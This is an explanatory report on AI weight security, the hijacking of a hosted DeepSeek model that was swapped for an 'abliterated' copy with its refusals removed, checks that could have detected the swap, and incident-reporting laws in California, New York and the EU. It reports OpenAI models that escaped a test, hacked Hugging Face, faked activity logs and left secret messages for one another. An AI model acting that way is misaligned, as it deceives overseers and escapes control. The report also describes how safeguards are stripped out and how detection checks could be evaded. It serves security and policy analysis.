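Hardware can protect weights from someone who has already taken over the software. With confidential computing, the processor keeps data encrypted in memory even while using it, so an administrator of the machine cannot simply read the weights. The processor can also produce a signed statement of which software it has loaded. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing would be a major improvement, though in mid-2024 it was not ready for production use. Special hardware can also enforce a limit on outgoing data, which an intruder cannot switch off with a stolen password.

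### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and used their advice to define five security levels. Each describes the attackers a system should be able to stop and includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers the system should stop | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers attacking at random | Encrypted weights; a log of who opens them |
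| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers; outside security tests |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Approval by several people; software that makes copying hard; regular checks for unauthorised changes |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Confidential computing; limits on outgoing data built into hardware |
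| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network |

RAND wrote in 2024 that nobody could yet reach SL5, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but much less about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others believed no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. RAND presents its lists of measures as a guide for security teams, and completing a list does not prove that a system is secure.

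*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is the first revision of a standard for data centres at the highest security level. It says the standard must also preserve developers' productivity and be easy to update. Such a standard could eventually give outside inspectors specific requirements to test.

Developers' public statements are less definite. OpenAI's precautions for GPT-6 Astra include stricter isolation and encrypted checkpoints, and Anthropic's measures of May 2025 resemble parts of SL3 and SL4. These are the companies' own descriptions, and a list of measures does not establish that a company has reached a security level, since a thief needs only one gap. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI was already tightening its security after an earlier incident when it was breached in May 2026, but the two compromised devices had not yet received the new settings.

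The same attack exposed a weakness in one of RAND's SL4 measures, which requires all software to carry a certain standard of proof about where and how it was built. VentureBeat explains that the malicious packages had valid proof of that standard, because the attackers had published them from the correct repository through the normal process, so the proof confirmed the packages' origin without establishing that they were safe.

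Nevo argues that market forces alone won't produce enough security. A developer would lose its investment if someone stole a model, which is a strong reason to protect it. But if the thief used the model to attack hospitals or banks, most of the damage would fall on others, so a company that considers only its own losses will spend too little.

### The replaced DeepSeek model

In November 2026 an intruder replaced a model at Prime Intellect instead of stealing one. Prime Intellect sells access to openly available models, including DeepSeek V4.1 Flash from the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

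According to Prime Intellect's *Notice regarding deepseek/deepseek-v4.1-flash, 8 to 10 November 2026* (2026), an unauthorised party replaced a deployment of the model with a publicly available "abliterated" copy, meaning someone had altered the weights to reduce or remove refusals. The copy was in use from 01:24 UTC on November 8 until 06:35 on November 10, just over 53 hours. The intruder left the rest of the model's setup unchanged.

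Prime Intellect later ran three standard sets of harmful requests on the altered weights:

| Test | Requests | Refused by the original | Refused by the replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| JailbreakBench | 100 | 98 | 1 |
| StrongREJECT | 313 | 304 | 2 |
| HarmBench | 240 | 198 | 0 |

These results also show that trained refusals would do little to prevent misuse of a stolen model. Someone had removed nearly all of the refusals from DeepSeek's model without reducing its scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, or τ-bench, a test of tool use. A thief with a closed model's weights could try the same thing.

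The ability tests missed the change because they contain harmless questions, which the original model would have answered anyway. Abliteration typically targets the internal activity associated with refusing and leaves most of the rest of the model unchanged. A customer who used the model to summarise invoices would probably have noticed nothing, but one who ran a public chatbot and relied on the model to refuse dangerous questions had lost that protection without warning.

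#### How it came to light

Prime Intellect has not explained how it noticed the swap or how the intruder got in. According to Faisal (2026), in *Hackers Quietly Swapped a Hosted DeepSeek Model for 53 Hours*, the public learned of the swap through OpenRouter, which had been sending customers' requests to the model. OpenRouter emailed the affected customers, attributing the swap to "an attacker with administrative access", and a developer known as Theo posted the email publicly.

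Faisal reports that traffic began moving back to the original model at 05:38 on November 10, almost an hour before the replacement handled its last request. This gradual change suggests that Prime Intellect's staff had found the problem by then and were restoring the service. The endpoint kept serving requests until 03:07 on November 13, by which time the company had taken the affected group of machines out of use. If the restored model ran on those machines, customers spent almost three more days using systems that an intruder had recently controlled.

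Prime Intellect published its notice on November 19, nine days after the swap ended. The company says it contacted every affected customer and advised those who relied on the model's refusals to review the answers they had received. The page's code includes an instruction for search engines not to list it, perhaps by oversight, which makes the notice harder to find for anyone the company didn't contact.

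The company found no evidence that the intruder had recorded prompts, stolen keys or reached other models. It bases this finding on the disks and memory of the machines involved, records of the intruder's sessions and every version of a proxy that the intruder had installed. No outside investigator has publicly confirmed the company's account.

Prime Intellect keeps no record of customers' requests, so it probably cannot tell which customers received answers that the original model would have refused to give. It has not said how many requests the replacement model handled. Customers who kept their own records can check them, but others may never know what answers their users received.

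The intruder's motive is unclear, since anyone could already download the altered weights. The notice appeared on the same day as the Dragos findings about breached hosting companies, but no public evidence connects the two.

#### Checks that could have caught the swap

Prime Intellect could have compared the weights with a known good copy. A short program can calculate a file's fingerprint, which changes if even one weight does. RAND's SL3 includes regular comparisons with a trusted baseline. But an administrator may be able to disable the check, and the intruder's proxy may have sent requests to a second copy while the original files stayed intact. A signed statement from the processor about which model it has loaded would be harder to get around, especially if a separate company verified it.

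Requiring a second person to approve each new deployment would also have helped, provided that a single administrator's login could not bypass the rule.

Customers could have sent a few harmful test questions at regular intervals. At the rates measured on JailbreakBench, ten such questions would normally produce nine or ten refusals from the original model and at most one from the replacement. An hourly test would have revealed the change quickly. If only some of the endpoint's traffic had gone to the replacement, customers would have needed more questions. They would also have needed the host's permission, because a safety classifier might otherwise have flagged their accounts.

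Refusal tests would not detect a subtler replacement, such as a model that behaves normally until it sees a secret phrase. An intruder could also recognise the test questions and send them to the original model. If the model is openly available, a customer can run a trusted copy and compare the probabilities that the copy and the hosted model assign to each token. Altered weights should produce small differences even on harmless text, though normal variation in hardware and software also produces some.

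After the Dragos report, OpenRouter planned ongoing tests for leaked or forwarded prompts. These would probably have missed this swap because, according to Prime Intellect, no prompts left its machines.

A company that hosts a public model has to protect its copy of the weights from being changed, because customers rely on the company to run the model they chose. RAND wrote that there is no value in securing particular copies of a model that is already public, but this is correct only about secrecy, since a thief could just download the model.

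## Laws that require developers to report incidents

Prime Intellect chose when to announce that an intruder had replaced one of its models, and developers had similar freedom in most earlier breaches. California and the European Union now require developers to report some incidents to the authorities, and New York will do so from January 1, 2027. But these laws mostly cover deaths, injuries and very large losses, and few jailbreaks or stolen logins are known to have caused such harm.

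### What California and New York count as an incident

California's duty comes from the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

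- "unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of" a frontier model's weights, but only if this "results in death or bodily injury";
- "Harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk";
- "Loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury";
- a model that "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to get round its controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

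Under the first trigger, a developer whose weights were stolen would not have to report the theft until someone was hurt. By then it might be unable to connect the injury to the theft, since the stolen copy would be running on someone else's machines. A rule requiring disclosure within 24 hours when there is an imminent risk of death doesn't make the theft reportable any sooner, because it applies only to events that already count as critical safety incidents.

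The same act's chapter on whistleblowers uses a broader definition, under which theft of weights also counts if it causes "damage to, or loss of, property". But that definition only helps to determine which employees the chapter protects, and it creates no duty to report.

The second trigger depends on the definition of catastrophic risk. A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, escaped control, or carried out a cyberattack or serious crime with "no meaningful human oversight". The espionage campaign run through Claude Code would probably fall outside this definition even if it had caused far more damage, because people approved its main steps.

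The definition excludes information that is publicly available in similar form from a source "other than a foundation model". This exclusion resembles the idea of capability gain but is narrower. For example, Anthropic played down the Amazon report on Fable 5 by showing that other AI models could produce the same output, which would not satisfy the exclusion.

The fourth trigger applies when a model deceives its developer, so it does not cover a person deceiving a model, as happens in most jailbreaks.

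New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same four triggers in the amended version that Governor Kathy Hochul signed on March 27, 2026. The original bill, on the New York State Senate website, was much broader. It covered theft of weights, the critical failure of technical controls and "unauthorized use of a frontier model", even if nobody was hurt, as long as the event provided "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the amendment also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones.

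New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, starting when they learn enough for "a reasonable belief" that one has occurred. California gives them 15 days from discovery. A company that investigated slowly could argue in California that it had not yet discovered the incident, but that argument would be harder to make in New York.

Both states require little detail. A report must give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of the model. New York's regulator can ask for more, including information after an incident, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

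### What the European Union requires

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, and to national authorities where appropriate. The Act presumes systemic risk for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The duty began on August 2, 2025, and the Commission gained the power to fine providers a year later. Providers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. In November 2025, the Commission proposed delaying the Act's rules on high-risk AI systems, but not this duty.

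The Act defines a serious incident as one that directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A single death is enough, so this threshold is far lower than the American threshold for catastrophic risk.

Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, set specific deadlines. The code is voluntary, but a developer can use it to show that it complies with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon have signed it, while Meta refused. A signatory must send a first report within:

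- 2 days, if its model's involvement led to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, which includes the theft of model weights;
- 10 days for a death;
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law.

The time limit for reporting starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved. The company must then send updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. The reports cover the chain of events and the root cause, so regulators should learn far more from them than from the American reports.

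It is unclear how the five-day deadline fits the Act. The Act's definition does not list a cybersecurity breach among its harms, so a company could argue that it need not report stolen weights until they have caused one of those harms. The code probably requires signatories to report the theft itself, because it names the theft separately from the resulting harm. The law firm Latham & Watkins notes in *EU AI Act* that the code leaves open the criteria for reporting serious incidents.

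| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | August 2, 2025; fines from August 2, 2026 |
| Who must report | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations | The same, if the model is developed, deployed or operating in New York | Providers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
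| Usual deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code |
| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | No separate deadline |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

For a company with annual revenue of $50 billion, the European maximum would be $1.5 billion, or 1,500 times California's maximum for one violation. The American fines apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Smaller developers of frontier models must report incidents too, but neither American statute sets a fine for them if they don't.

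### How California has applied its law

The only public decision about SB 53's reporting threshold concerns an incident in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped from an internal test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to the San Francisco news site Mission Local, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services told legislators on August 10 that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report.

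*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) examined the same question in July. Three of the four triggers require actual harm on a scale that the hack did not cause. It was uncertain whether the fourth applied, partly because nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the models had tried to hide their actions. Even if they had, someone would still need to show that the incident demonstrated a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

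Evidence of deception emerged later that month. According to Mission Local, the research group METR found that the models had faked parts of their activity logs and left secret messages for one another. This makes the fourth trigger more plausible than it was on August 10, but the office does not appear to have publicly changed its view.

The decision suggests that California reads its law narrowly. If an attack on another company by roughly 700 AI agents did not count as a reportable incident, a developer has little reason to think that an ordinary jailbreak would.

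### Five earlier breaches under these laws

The answers in the table are interpretations of the legal texts, because no authority has ruled on any of the five events. They treat each law as if it had been in force when the events happened. The third column shows how much New York's amendment changed.

| Event | California and New York | New York's original bill | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
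| Amazon's report on Fable 5 | No: nobody was hurt, and the model did not deceive Anthropic | Doubtful: a safeguard failed, but there was little evidence of greater danger | No serious incident; possibly an updated safety report |
| EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot | No: no injury or catastrophic loss | No: no evidence of greater risk of critical harm | No, unless attackers had used it |
| Access to Claude Mythos Preview | No: no known access to the weights and no known injury | Probably: unauthorised use of a model with dangerous hacking abilities | Possibly, as a serious cybersecurity breach |
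| Distillation through false accounts | No: the copiers used ordinary answers, not the weights | Arguable: unauthorised use, but the increase in risk is hard to show | Probably not |
| Prime Intellect's replaced model | No: no known injury, and the company hosted another developer's model | No: the duty fell on developers, not hosts | No: Prime Intellect was not the model's provider |

None of the laws clearly required a report for any of the five incidents. The strongest case for requiring one is Mythos Preview under the European code, because an outside group's use of a restricted model sounds like a serious security breach. But the group did not take the model's weights, and there is no public evidence that it hacked anyone. Anthropic could reasonably argue that a misused login is not serious enough to report, and the code gives the AI Office little basis to disagree.

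Under the code, the Amazon report could also have reached the AI Office through an updated safety report. Signatories give the office a safety report on each model, and they must update it if they have reason to believe that their justification for accepting the model's risks no longer holds. The code lists near misses among its examples of such reasons. Anthropic considered Amazon's technique minor, so it would probably have seen no need for an update. A universal jailbreak for biological weapons would be much harder to dismiss, even if nobody had used it.

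When prompts or emails are stolen, data-protection law is more useful than any of the new AI laws. SB 53 and the RAISE Act are aimed at catastrophes, so they would not have applied even if criminals had used the EchoLeak flaw to read thousands of mailboxes. The EU's GDPR would have applied. It generally requires a company responsible for personal data to notify the regulator within 72 hours of learning of a breach.

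Distillation also falls outside the state laws, even when it is worth a lot of money. SB 53 counts losses of intangible property towards its $1 billion threshold only if they result from a model helping with weapons, committing a crime on its own or escaping control, whereas here people were copying the model's answers.

Another gap is that all three regimes place the reporting duty on the company that trained the model, although hosts often hold the evidence and may be the ones that attackers break into. In the Prime Intellect case, for example, DeepSeek had no special knowledge of what happened on Prime Intellect's machines. If a replaced model had led to someone's injury, DeepSeek might have had to report an incident that only Prime Intellect could describe.

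SB 53 also requires large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks, including their practices for protecting unreleased weights. It prohibits them from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. California's attorney general could therefore sue a company for giving a misleading account of a breach, even if the company had no duty to report it.

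### What companies have filed

No incident report under any of these laws appears to be public. SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to produce an anonymised summary each year from January 1, 2027. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the State Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying" with the law, according to Mission Local. An absence of reports could mean that developers are not complying or that no incident has met the high threshold, and outsiders cannot tell which.

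New York has only begun preparing to enforce its RAISE Act. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) reports that the state opened its registration portal on November 10. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the attorney general announced an enforcement unit a week later. The state's first summary of incidents is not due until 2028, and the European AI Office does not appear to have published any incident reports or totals either.

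### Voluntary channels

Because the legal duties are so narrow, most warnings about breaches still depend on voluntary arrangements. These arrangements inform different recipients, and none guarantees that affected users will learn of a breach.

A US executive order of June 2026 provides for a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. Anthropic promised to take part when the government lifted its restrictions on Fable 5. A clearinghouse suits a flaw like EchoLeak, which had a definite fix and an owner, but is less suited to jailbreaks, because the same technique may work on several companies' models and each company has to retrain its own safeguards. The government does not appear to have published figures on what it has received.

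The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body that proposed a severity scale for jailbreaks in November, is better placed to share details of jailbreaks. In 2025 its members agreed to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. One member could warn the others about a technique within hours. Whether any member did so with the technique in Amazon's report is not public. Many of the companies involved in other breaches, including Prime Intellect and the Chinese developers, are not members.

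On November 9, 2026, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, promising to share alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, while the United States, China, Google and Meta did not. These alerts could cross borders more easily than a report to a state agency, but the Call sets no deadlines, so a company could delay an alert without breaking a specific promise.

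### Whether reports should be public

Both American laws exempt incident reports from public-records requests. The California legislature reasoned that releasing a report could "threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident". A report describing a jailbreak that still works would show attackers how to use it.

Confidentiality also makes companies more willing to report. A developer that expects to lose $20 million in sales if customers learn of a breach would not publish it to avoid a $1 million fine, even if the fine were certain. A confidential report would cost the developer much less, so a small fine might be enough to make it report. States that want candid public reports would probably need penalties closer to the European ones.

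The strongest argument for disclosing incidents publicly is that other people need the information. For example, Dragos did not name the three breached hosting companies it found, so some of their customers may not know that they should replace their keys. A confidential report to an agency in Sacramento would have helped those customers only if the agency had passed on a warning.

When a company publishes its account of an incident, outsiders can check it. Arnold and Llerena point out that much of the useful analysis of the Hugging Face incident came from academics, other companies' staff and critics online, who noticed what OpenAI's account had left out. They also note that a company that discloses voluntarily attracts more scrutiny than one that keeps quiet. Requiring every developer to publish would remove that disadvantage.

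Under SB 53, the public sees only the annual summary. If the state reviews an incident just after publishing one summary, the public could wait a year to learn of it, and any passwords or keys involved would need replacing long before then. Because so few companies are above the threshold, the state may also struggle to publish anything useful without revealing which company was involved. If it reviewed only one incident in a year, almost any detail could identify the developer.

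A better arrangement would have separate reports for the agency, affected customers and the public. The agency would receive the full account at once, including the technique. Affected customers would promptly receive a private warning that told them what to replace or check. The public would receive a short notice giving the company and product, the dates, the kind of exposure and the fix. The company could withhold the technique from the public until the fix was in place, as in coordinated disclosure.

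Companies that publish a notice would still lose some business, and the notice could alert attackers to a weakness even without the details. But ordinary software vendors accept both risks when they publish a CVE entry, and attackers who already know the technique learn nothing new from a notice.

The agency must also be able to use the reports it receives. California can pass reports to its legislature, its governor and the federal government, and New York can share them with other government bodies. Arnold and Llerena warn that some state laws restrict the sharing of companies' assessments of the risks from using their models internally, even though federal agencies are often better equipped to judge national security threats.

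### Proposed changes

The Hugging Face incident has increased support for stronger laws, including from OpenAI. In August the company asked for SB 53 to be strengthened, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. In September Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new AI safety plans, as CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports, and on November 18 his office announced next steps on mandatory standards and oversight. He cannot change the four triggers by order. SB 53 requires yearly recommendations on updating its definitions, but only those that determine which models and developers it covers. The legislature would have to amend the law to make stolen weights reportable before anyone is hurt.

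New York legislators introduced a second bill, the RAISE Act 2.0, at the end of October. It would give companies 72 hours to report a significant increase in a model's risk, according to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026). A serious universal jailbreak might qualify even if it injured no one. The bill would also require state-licensed examiners to check companies' safety practices. Ben Snyder of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, told StateScoop that regulators now get much of their information from voluntary disclosures and employees who speak out.

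Arnold and Llerena would go further and require developers to report model theft and loss of control even when no harm results. To limit the burden, they suggest letting a company that is still dealing with an incident send a simple notice first and a full report later. They also want agencies to have the power to investigate, because a regulator often won't know what to ask until after an incident.

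In early December 2026, Congress was considering three major proposals, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. All three would create a federal regulator in the Commerce Department, and none would override stronger state laws, so developers could still have to report incidents to California and New York. The SAFE AI Act would make the biggest change to how the government gets information, by placing government evaluators inside AI companies. The evaluators might learn of a breach without waiting for the company to decide whether it was reportable, though most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start.
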